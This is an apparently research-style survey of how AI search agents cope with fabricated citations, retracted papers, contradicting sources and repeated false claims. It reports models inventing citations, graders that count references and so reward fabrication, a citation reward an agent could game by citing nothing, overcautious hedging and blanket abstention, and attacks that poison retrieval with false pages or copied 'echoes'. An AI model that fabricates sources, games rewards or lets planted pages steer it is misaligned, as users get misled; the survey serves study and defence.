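Checking the paper that the agent is reading may not be enough, because real papers now cite invented ones. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues on their audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In its opening lines, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces, they define a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found at least one in about 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025, and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. That is roughly a tenfold rise. (News reports also mention a twelvefold rise, which probably counts individual references.)

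The audit couldn't determine the cause of the fake references. Careless use of AI writing tools is an obvious possibility, but paper mills and deliberate misconduct are also possible. Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, and that its validation estimated how many of the flagged references were fake but not how many fakes it had missed. The true rate could therefore be higher.

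In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz says that an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted a fake citation, which got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. He also told CBS News that none of the faulty papers his team identified had been corrected or retracted. An agent that looks up one of those papers will therefore find a real article with no notice attached.

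Even so, 1 in 277 is a low rate, and one invented reference doesn't discredit everything else in a paper. A genuine guideline that cites an invented trial for one recommendation may still give sound advice on dosage. The agent should therefore look up the reference behind the particular claim its answer depends on. Invented references are rare enough that most failed lookups in published papers will involve real references missing from the index, so the agent needs to follow up a failed lookup before acting on it.

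A reference can also be real but not support the claim. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) treat contextually unsupported citations as a problem alongside fabricated ones. Databases can catch only fabricated citations. To catch unsupported ones, the agent has to open the cited paper and compare it with the claim.

### What makes language models invent citations

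An agent can also invent references when it writes an answer. Naboulsi studied this in models without a search tool, and publicly registered the hypotheses and planned analyses before the data existed. The study uses 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. A third of them have a well-known source, a third have a real but obscure one, and a third have none, so any citation offered for the last group must be invented or irrelevant.

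The first experiment compared twelve versions of three open models, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, from the raw model to the finished assistant. On questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the raw models to 56.7% in the finished ones. Most of the increase came with supervised training, the first stage after the raw model. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the obscure questions, where a real source exists but a model is unlikely to remember it. It didn't, either in the original twelve versions or with three more added.

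The raw models seldom cited anything, so their low rate doesn't show that they cited carefully. The raw 13-billion-parameter model gave a citation in 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for the finished version.

The second experiment changed only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised the finished and partly trained models' estimated fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a long, detailed answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so the length of the answer explains just part of the effect. Another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. These are the raw shares of responses with a fabricated citation, for raw and trained models together:

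| Question | No instruction | Citations requested | Uncertainty permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known source exists | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Obscure source exists | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% |
| No source exists | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% |

Telling models they could be uncertain reduced fabrication for every kind of question, most of all where no source existed. But the share of responses with any citation also fell, from 67.7% to 31.9%, and the fabrication rates don't show how many genuine references were lost. The effect also varied a lot between models. Still, adding one sentence to the prompt cut fabrication by about three-quarters on the questions where abstaining was right, so much of the fabrication must come from how models interpret the task, not only from gaps in their knowledge.

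In the third experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a model's internal activations differ when it writes a fake citation. A simple classifier trained on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model scored a fake citation higher than a real one in 88.6% of comparisons, on questions not used in training. A classifier trained to separate true from false general statements did no better than chance on citations. A developer might use these scores to decide which references to look up first. The result doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake, and Naboulsi tested only this one model, in a compressed form.

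The fourth experiment tested whether a grader that doesn't check citations would favour the models that fabricate more. Naboulsi trained a small scoring model on surface features, such as the number and format of citations, with no information on whether the cited works exist. It scored the finished assistant's response higher than the raw model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs where both responses had the same number of citations. The scoring model was mostly counting references, so a training reward that counts them without checking them would favour fabrication.

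Naboulsi acknowledges that these findings don't prove such rewards caused the fabrication. Trained models may be more obedient, and a model that obeys a request for citations when it can't look any up will invent some. The absolute rates are also uncertain because they depend on the error-prone checks described above and on one person's labels.

### Rewarding citations that exist

If unchecked citations encourage fabrication, a natural remedy is to check them during training. Goyal did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using the verification program as the source of the reward. The model had no search tool, so it had to recall real papers from memory. For an answer with *N* references, the reward is

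*R* = (valid − 2 × invalid)/*N* − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation),

and *R* = −1 if there are no references at all. An invalid reference costs twice what a valid one earns.

After 750 steps of GRPO training, the share of fabricated references on 40 held-out medical questions fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The model gave about as many references per answer as before. Results improved on 30 of the 40 questions, but further training made them slightly worse overall. These results come from a student project with one test set and one random seed.

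Goyal set the reward for citing nothing at −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by leaving out references, but this penalty was too small. If a share *q* of the references is valid, the main part of the reward is *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2, which is above −1 only if *q* is more than one-third. The model's share was 14.5% before training and 23.3% at its best, when its average reward was −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. It probably didn't learn to do so because it rarely or never tried, which is also why agents don't learn to abstain without a warm start.

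The model would have done even better to cite only the one or two papers it was surest of, since the reward is an average over references. For a model without search, leaving out any reference it can't recall reliably would be a reasonable form of abstention. Goyal found no sign of this, as the answers with positive rewards contained 7.5 references on average.

The reward depends on whether a cited paper exists, not on whether it is relevant. After training, the model referred more often to famous journals and landmark trials. This helped on a question about cancer treatment, but on a niche question the model cited famous papers that were off topic. A search agent trained this way could learn to attach well-known papers to any claim. A retracted paper would also earn the full reward, because its record still exists. A reward for sound sourcing would also have to check the paper's status and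 whether it supports the claim.

### What models remember about retractions

A model's memory can't replace a status check. In Thelwall's main test, three models without web access had to judge from titles and abstracts whether each of 161 retracted articles had been retracted. GPT-OSS 120B wrongly labelled 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%.

The models had close to the best possible chance of recognising these retractions, because the articles were among those that had attracted the most attention online and had been retracted before October 2023, months before the models' training data ended. All three models recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, far more than chance would produce, so they had evidently learned something about those retractions. None of them recognised 125 of the others. Even when a model was right, the reason it gave was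 usually partly or completely wrong.

Given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles that were supposed to be in good standing, the models wrongly labelled an article as retracted in only 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers. But retractions are also rare, so false alarms can still outnumber correct flags. Suppose 200 of 100,000 papers have been retracted and a model recognises 15% of them, the average in Thelwall's test. It will correctly flag 30 papers and, at the false-alarm rate above, wrongly flag about 57 others. So when a model flags a paper from memory, the agent should look up whether it was retracted before discarding it.

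This may be partly because training data often contain a retracted paper but not its retraction. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts for training language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. In a sample of 145 confirmed matches, the collection did not mention the retraction for 115, or 79%. Gracia relied on an AI model for these readings and did not show that the collection causes any particular wrong answer.

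Human readers miss retractions too. Of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia found in OpenAlex, 212 were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. An agent may therefore find a retracted result in a newer paper that doesn't mention the retraction.

Models do much better when their input includes a paper's retraction status. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED" at the start of the title. Given the full text, the models recognised this in eight of nine cases. The practical course is therefore to look up the status and put it next to the document before the agent reasons about it.

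### Retracted, corrected, superseded or merely old

A retraction is a formal act by a publisher, and an agent shouldn't infer one from a paper's age or from a later study that disagrees. Each status calls for something different. For the melvatine trial:

| Status of the trial report | What the agent should find | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | A notice withdrawing the paper | Stop using it as support and look for other evidence |
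| Under an expression of concern | A journal's warning that the paper may be unreliable | Look for other evidence; mention the warning if it uses the paper |
| Corrected | A notice changing part of the paper | Use the corrected version |
| Superseded | A newer report of the same trial | Answer from the newer report |
| Old | Only an early date | Use it, after checking for newer evidence |

A correction can matter more than a retraction. If the journal corrects the rate of second strokes on melvatine from 9% to 12%, the same as on placebo, the paper still stands, but the answer to whether melvatine helps prevent second strokes changes from yes to no. A correction to an author's address doesn't affect the answer. An agent that notices only the word "correction" can't distinguish these two cases.

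Gracia tested whether models can tell a corrected text from the original, using 59 corrections to European Union laws. Five models saw both versions and had to choose the one that applies. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and naming the law made no difference. When labels gave each version's date and marked the newer one as a correction, the models chose it 93% of the time, and the four larger models almost always did. This test was easy because the labels nearly gave away the answer, but it does show that the models lacked the status information and could use it once they had it.

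Whether a document is out of date depends on the question. A 2015 stroke guideline is the right source for what doctors recommended that year, but not for how to treat a stroke today. Similarly, a retracted paper can be the primary evidence of what it claimed, as long as the answer mentions the retraction.

A retraction also doesn't prove that the finding is false. Gracia counted the reasons in the Retraction Watch data for the papers matched in peS2o. The listed reasons, sometimes several per paper, were errors or unreliable results for 27% of papers, paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22%, image problems for 17%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. If a journal withdrew the melvatine report because the same team had already published it elsewhere, the agent can use the earlier publication, but it can't rely on either one if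 the reason was that the patients were invented.

### When one retraction should lead to abstention

The agent should check whether the answer still has enough support without the retracted paper or anything that depends on it. If the publisher retracts the melvatine trial, a second trial with different patients still counts as support, but a guideline that relied on the retracted trial doesn't. If the agent finds only the guideline, it should abstain.

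Reviews that pool several trials are harder. A review might combine the withdrawn trial of 3,000 patients with two others of 200 patients each. The withdrawn trial would then supply 88% of the patients, even though the review appears to offer independent evidence from three trials. The agent should look for a new analysis that excludes the withdrawn trial, or read the two small trials directly. If they are too small to settle the question, it should abstain. If the withdrawn trial had supplied only 200 of the 3,400 patients, the review's conclusion would probably still hold.

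*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* classed 17 of 299 systematic reviews as heavily contaminated because they cited paper-mill articles at least three times. One of these cited 13 retracted paper-mill articles, and another was among the sources for a US government rule on which cancers count as related to the World Trade Center attacks. A citation doesn't show that the review's conclusion depended on the paper-mill article, so the agent still has to find out what the article contributed.

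Sometimes only part of an answer loses its support. If the withdrawn trial was the only source on melvatine's effect in people with diabetes, the agent can abstain on that question and still report what sound trials found in other patients.

### A score for handling retractions

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, a position paper about AI systems that do scientific research, proposes a score for how well a system deals with retracted work:

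*R*ₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. Chauhan argues that benchmarks need such a score, citing earlier tests of chatbots. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problems. In another, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers.

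Consider four responses to the melvatine question after the trial's retraction:

| Response | Supporting citations | Retracted, without a warning | *R*ₐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, from the retracted trial, with four sound papers on side issues | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Yes, from four sound trials and the retracted one | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Yes, from four sound trials, leaving out the retracted one | 4 | 0 | 1 |
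| Abstains and cites nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two responses score the same, although the first has lost its only real evidence and the second would still be right without the retracted trial. This is because the score counts citations but ignores how much the answer depends on each one. Abstaining also gets full marks, even when four sound trials are available, so using this score as the only reward would train an agent to abstain on everything.

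Chauhan also points out that retractions are so rare in the literature as a whole that a system citing broadly might score about 0.998 without checking anything. So the score is only informative for topics with many retracted papers.

Thelwall, Gracia and Chauhan don't train agents, and neither Naboulsi nor Goyal trains one to abstain on retracted sources. The closest training study is Abouzahra's NAQD-Env, in which a supplier's certificate can become invalid, but the simulator notifies the agent when this happens. To train both the lookup and the abstention, a developer could use matched retraction examples like the earlier ones for melvatine and leave the agent to look up each paper's status. The reward would have to cover the answer as well as the citations, so that an agent can't score well by citing nothing.

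## Choosing, qualifying or abstaining when documents contradict each other

Two genuine trials of melvatine can pass every lookup and still disagree. The agent usually shouldn't abstain in that case, and its response should depend on why the trials disagree.

### Kinds of contradiction

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements between search results by cause and gives the right response to each. The first four rows below follow its scheme and use its examples. The last row adds a case the scheme omits, with an invented example.

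| Why the documents differ | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | Asked who has the biggest airport, one page names King Fahd in Saudi Arabia (by area) and another names Atlanta (by passengers) | Give both answers and explain the difference |
| A newer fact has replaced an older one | Pages from different years say that 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the newest figure |
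| One source is wrong | One page says that season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on 4 April 2017, another says 30 May | Follow the sound source and answer 4 April |
| Experts disagree | Some medical sources recommend intermittent fasting for people with diabetes, others advise against it | Report the dispute and what each side says |
| Nothing the agent can find settles it | Two anonymous pages give the daily dose of melvatine as 10 mg and 100 mg, and further searches find no official label | Abstain |

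In the last two rows, the agent doesn't pick a side. It presents both positions on fasting because the user learns something from hearing them, but it withholds both doses because a user who hears "10 mg or 100 mg" might take 100 mg.

Sometimes the contradiction disappears when the agent reads further. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's short excerpts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles tied these dates to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car. In the *Prison Break* case, a fuller page lists the season as running from 4 April to 30 May, so the other page probably gives the last episode's date as the first's.

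### Recognising why documents disagree

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Trained annotators labeled the type of conflict for each question and found 115 ambiguous questions, 115 disputes, 62 cases of outdated information, 5 of misinformation, and 161 questions without a conflict. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't show how common each type is on the web. The annotators could also mark a conflict as "other" but never did. Conflicts that nothing can settle may therefore be rare among top search results, or the annotators may have counted them as disputes.

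Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of five models, correctly identified the type of conflict in 65.3% of the questions. When the models answered without help, 59–68% of their responses suited the type of conflict. Telling them the correct type raised this by 24 points on average, but having them predict the type first raised it by only 9. Disputes were the hardest type, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode handled 36.2% of them properly without help. In the rest, it tended to present only one side or favour it. On questions with a single right answer, it often hedged instead of just answering.

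Newer models are only somewhat better at this. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used 406 of the same questions and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%. Eleven "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text, scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. Removing publication dates made no significant difference to any of the decision models or to Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models seem to recognise outdated pages from their wording, so an old page that reads as current could easily mislead them.

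Khatri and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the benefit of predicting the type. When one language model judged the answers, the share rated suitable rose from 87.9% to 91.6% if the answering model received a predicted type. With another judge, the share fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, a statistically insignificant drop. Giving the answering model the correct type clearly improved the results with both judges.

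### Weighing evidence or following it

To choose the sound source, a model must weigh evidence instead of repeating whatever it reads. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Waterloo, tests which models do this. In its first study, six models answered health questions using different kinds of documents. Their agreement with the correct answers was close to 100% when the documents were helpful, but could fall close to zero when the documents were false and written from scratch. Adding a single helpful document to an otherwise false set improved the results substantially.

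In the second study, five models checked claims about COVID-19 and news rumours. They often reversed their verdict when the document took the opposite position. This may be reasonable, since a model that sees only one document and knows nothing else about the claim has little reason to reject the document. When documents conflicted, the models' verdicts also depended on the order in which the documents appeared. This is better evidence of poor weighing, because the order has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

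Real documents can mislead models without containing an outright falsehood. RAGuard, a dataset that Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) present in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with true-or-false verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Its 16,331 documents are Reddit posts. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 each post with the claim and labelled the post "misleading" if GPT-4 then reached the wrong verdict. These are the accuracies of four of the eight models they tested:

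| Model | No documents | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none. The last column overstates the problem, because Zeng and colleagues selected posts that had misled a model. The middle column is a fairer test, although Reddit is a poor place to check a political claim and nearly three-quarters of the posts were unrelated to the verdict. In one example, a model abandoned a correct verdict on a claim about 2010 because of a post about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

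In a small comparison with people on 64 claims, two non-experts became more accurate when they saw the posts, and two experts did about equally well with and without them. The models are old by now, and RAGuard gives no credit for abstaining, since any response other than "true" or "false" counts as wrong.

### Giving each document its own agent

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use a debate to make a model weigh documents without retraining it. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers the question from that document alone. An aggregator, also a language model, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The copies read it and may revise their answers. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

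Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a false one gives 1998 for the player. The aggregator should keep 1963 and 1956, because they refer to different people, and drop 1998. Because every document has its own advocate, the aggregator is less likely to overlook the professor when most documents are about the player.

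To test this, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. Each question has one to three right answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents. Each question also comes with up to two false documents, made by replacing the right answer in a real page with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one. They also used two existing datasets: FaithEval, in which some documents are false, and AmbigDocs, which has ambiguous questions. The table compares debate with putting all the documents into a single prompt.

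| Model | FaithEval, prompt → debate | AmbigDocs, prompt → debate | RAMDocs, prompt → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

Debate helped in every case, but much less on RAMDocs, where the model has to keep some conflicting answers and reject others. There, it helped Llama answer nine more questions correctly out of 500. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the answers rather than from repeated argument. On FaithEval, the aggregator raised Llama's score by 19 points and the extra rounds raised it by 5.3. Accuracy still fell when Wang and colleagues added more documents making the same false claim.

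Debate works with any model, including commercial ones that outside developers can't retrain, but three rounds with the average of 5.5 documents take about 20 model calls per question instead of one. The copies can't look anything up, so the aggregator has to judge a false page by comparing it with the other pages or with what the model learned in training. Since every RAMDocs question has at least one correct answer supported by a genuine document, these results don't show whether debate would lead to abstention when it should.

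### Training a model to judge each document

In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) train a model to follow a similar procedure. The model first writes down whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, along with a key fact and a rough label for the quality of the source. It then names the type of conflict, using Cattan and colleagues' scheme. Finally, it either answers with citations or abstains with a fixed sentence.

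Mishra and colleagues trained four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to imitate such reasoning, using 943 examples including a small validation set. The correct response was to abstain in 294 of these and to answer in the rest. The test had 608 answerable questions and 128 on which the model should abstain. They scored abstention using F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of those 128 questions on which the model abstained. The trained models all scored at least 0.826, while no untrained model scored above 0.429. The trained models maintained this performance when the prompt was cut from 1,965 words to 40.

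Prompting alone was much less effective. Three of the untrained models abstained on none of the 128 questions when prompted to take notes on each document before answering, and on 32 to 85 when the prompt included worked examples. The two models that Mishra and colleagues trained on the final responses without the written reasoning also did worse under the 40-word prompt.

However, the trained models learned when to answer more than which document to rely on. On questions with a single right answer, they gave that answer more often than the untrained models in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Only 20 of the 943 examples involved misinformation, so the models had little practice at rejecting a false source.

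The abstention scores may also overstate how well the models abstain. All 128 test questions that call for abstention come from one earlier dataset, which also supplied abstention examples for training, while the answerable test questions come from elsewhere. The models could therefore have learned to abstain when they recognise that dataset's style. Those questions also test whether a model can tell that the documents are insufficient to answer, rather than whether it can tell that a conflict between them can't be resolved.

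### Telling the model which sources to trust

Another option is to rate the sources before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) does this by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. With weights of 1 for journals and 0.5 for forums, for example, a forum post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 and ranks below a journal article with a similarity of 0.7. On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72 without any training. In that collection, the documents' metadata revealed which sources were unreliable, but a forgery that passes for a journal article would keep its high rank.

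A model that sees such ratings can rely on them too much. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave fact-checking models evidence and labelled each source as high or low trust. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and to state their confidence and whether they needed to search further. Su and colleagues then swapped the high and low labels without changing the text. They argue that the swap should change a model's confidence and whether it requests another search, but not its verdict.

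In practice, the verdict often changed too. One claim was that ICE, the US immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's site, 5,396 and 5,872. A model with 4 billion parameters judged the claim supported, with 95% confidence, when given high-trust labels, but judged the evidence insufficient when given low-trust labels.

Reinforcement learning made a larger model, Qwen3-8B, more sensitive to trust labels. It changed 10.5% of its confident verdicts when the labels changed before GRPO training, and 15.0% afterwards. The whole increase came from verdicts that switched to or from "insufficient". The reward didn't use trust labels, but every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, which may have taught the model to give the labels too much weight.

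As a remedy, Su and colleagues trained on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the swapped ones, and rewarded the same verdict both times. This lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model but had no detectable effect in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a lower trust label should lead to abstention. If the only report on melvatine comes from an untrustworthy site, abstaining is sensible even if the text is clear. But a claim's having a low-trust source isn't evidence against it, so changing the labels on all the sources together should never turn "supported" into "refuted". That switch accounted for 13–40% of the changed verdicts in the main test, depending on the model, and the remedy didn't reduce it.

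### Does conflict alone justify abstaining?

A simple rule would be to abstain whenever documents contradict each other. At least one of them must be wrong, and an agent that abstains can't pass on the error. The fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC roughly follows this rule. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, a model should withhold a definite verdict when the evidence both supports and refutes a claim, whereas in RAGuard the model should still work out the answer.

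If an agent abstained whenever documents contradicted each other, anyone who can publish one false page could stop it from answering. Suppose several sound trials agree that melvatine prevents second strokes. A competitor could make the agent abstain by posting a page that denies this, even if the page convinced no one.

Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions on which the search results agreed, and rewrote one result for each so that it gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported some kind of conflict for 25.0% of the questions before the change and 71.9% after it, so an agent that abstained whenever the model reported a conflict would have abstained at those rates. The model correctly identified misinformation in 52.1% of the altered cases, which gave it grounds to disregard the false page and answer the question.

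Abstaining is still better than repeating the false claim, especially about medicine. But the agent can first weigh the quality and independence of the sources, and abstain only if that doesn't settle the question.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether melvatine works, and a registered trial with a positive result is 19 times as likely to appear if the drug works as if it doesn't. The trial raises the odds to 19 to 1, or 95%. An anonymous page with the opposite claim might be only 1.5 times as likely to appear if the drug doesn't work as if it does. The page lowers the odds to 19/1.5, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93%. A penalty of 9 sets the abstention threshold at 90%, so the agent should still answer yes. It can also mention the page and explain why it gave the page little weight.

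If the contradicting document is a second registered trial of equal weight, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the agent should report the disagreement unless a pooled analysis resolves it. If the agent finds that the second trial's registration number belongs to another study, it can discard that trial and return to 95%.

The numbers are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them, which current models may do badly. Forgers can also imitate quality, as with the fake ratings and certificates in Bi and colleagues' tests. A forger can therefore still silence an agent that weighs its sources, but doing so takes a document that survives checking, not just any web page.

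The agent also needs to count sources correctly. If the competitor posts the same anonymous claim on three sites, it is still one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 93%. An agent that mistook the copies for independent sources would divide the odds by 1.5 three times, arrive at 85%, and abstain.

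## Training the agent to search past repeated false claims

Copies can do far more damage than in that example. Suppose the competitor posts the anonymous claim on ten sites. An agent that counts every page separately divides the odds that melvatine works by 1.5 ten times, so its confidence falls to 25% instead of 93%, and it answers no.

### Why ten copies are one piece of evidence

A page is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely to make the claim if the claim were false. A site that reposts whatever it finds will repost a false claim as readily as a true one, so once the agent has read the original, the copy shouldn't change its odds that the claim is true. A copy on a site that checks claims before reposting them should raise those odds. If the site reposts every true claim but rejects one false claim in five, it is 1/0.8 times as likely to repost a claim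 that is true, and the agent should multiply the odds by 1.25.

To count sources properly, an agent has to check where each one's information came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) makes this check part of how a language model grades search agents. The grader traces each cited source to its "evidence root", the place its support originally came from, and passes the answer only if the sources have at least two different roots. A repost has the same root as the original, and several channels of one organisation share a single root. Two reporters who gathered facts separately at the same event count as two roots. An article has no root of its own if it attributes a claim with "multiple outlets report".

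Copying is common even where nobody intends to deceive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and so left out the matching articles for many copies. In a labelled set of 150 linked pairs, most were news-agency stories (52 pairs), articles shared between newspapers with the same owner (40) or other syndicated material (22). Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

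Manipulators can also exploit the rule that copies count once. Engel's workshop abstract, *Dependence Falsification in Group Deliberation*, points out that they often accuse scientists or newspapers of copying from each other while presenting their own claims as independently supported. An agent therefore can't rely on a page's claims about which sources are independent.

### How models count copies

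Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models give copies extra weight. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had nothing to go on but the reports, and asked whether each claim was true. These are the shares of false claims that the models accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
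|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models were much more likely to believe a claim in three copies than in one, and a note explaining that the copies were reprints of a single story made no significant difference. For the Gemini models, the rise from one report to three identical ones was not significant. Rewording did matter to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. (Why the small models accepted ten copies less often than three is unclear, though some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit.)

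Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three copies of a report should be as convincing as one copy, which it accepted 64% of the time, but with the note it accepted nothing, including true claims about invented people. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Engel's first kind of manipulator could exploit this by attaching such a label to honest reports. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and none could search for more evidence.

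Search agents make a similar mistake. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which research agents without additional training treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. The study reduced this effect with a "provenance gate", which merges pages that share an underlying template so that they count once.

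Asking several agents doesn't help much if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge who could see the original material.

### What eight copies do to a search agent

Yang and colleagues studied this problem in agents trained by reinforcement learning, then developed a training method, EchoSpec, to correct it. They call a paraphrased copy of a claim that adds no support of its own an *echo*. Their test has 1,114 questions, each requiring at least two facts from Wikipedia and paired with a known passage that states the answer. They add one, three or eight echoes of a wrong answer and leave the real passage in place.

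The wrong answers are plausible and of the right type, such as a nearby year. This makes the test harder than one with arbitrary errors, because models are more likely to adopt a wrong answer they already find plausible, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026).

A single echo of a wrong answer overturned 29–48% of the answers that four agents had got right on the clean collection. Eight echoes overturned 58–73% across five untrained models and seven published search agents. Larger models were no more resistant, with a rate of 61% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 63% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The agents followed true echoes just as readily. Eight echoes of the right answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight of the wrong one lowered it to 5–9%. With either kind of echo, Search-R1 went from about 2.5 searches per question to 1.9,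 because it stopped once a passage stated an answer.

Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning makes agents more likely to defer to repeated false claims. Search-R1 did so four to five percentage points more often than the model it was trained from. But three of the seven published agents had rates between 58.6% and 61.9%, close to the untrained model's 58.8%.

The most useful result comes from splitting the runs by whether the agent retrieved the primary evidence. This table covers only questions that each agent had answered correctly on the clean collection:

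| Agent | Found the evidence, one echo | Found the evidence, eight echoes | Deference at eight echoes, evidence found | Deference at eight echoes, evidence not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 52.6% | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained with a right-or-wrong reward | 72.0% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Trained with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

The main effect of eight echoes was to keep agents from finding the evidence. The echoes took the top places in the results, and agents stopped searching before they got past them. Agents that had found the evidence gave the false answer in 25–34% of cases with eight echoes, no more than the 27–39% with one. Agents that hadn't found it gave the false answer in 70–85% of cases.

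The agent trained with the right-or-wrong reward deferred to the false claim about 67% of the time overall. It missed the evidence in 68.8% of cases and deferred in 81.9% of those, compared with 33.7% of the cases where it found the evidence. If it had found the evidence as often as it did with one echo, and nothing else had changed, it would have deferred about 47% of the time.

"Nothing else" is a strong assumption because agents probably find the evidence more often on easier questions, where they would also be harder to fool. Some cells also contain few questions. The untrained model answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly on the clean collection, so its 30.8% is based on roughly 40 questions.

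### Why filtering is not enough

One defence is to detect the copies and remove them. Metales and colleagues tried this with models that have to decide which claims in a stream of news reports to believe. When the models saw only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied lies they accepted fell by 10–24 percentage points, depending on the model, and they accepted almost as many true claims as before.

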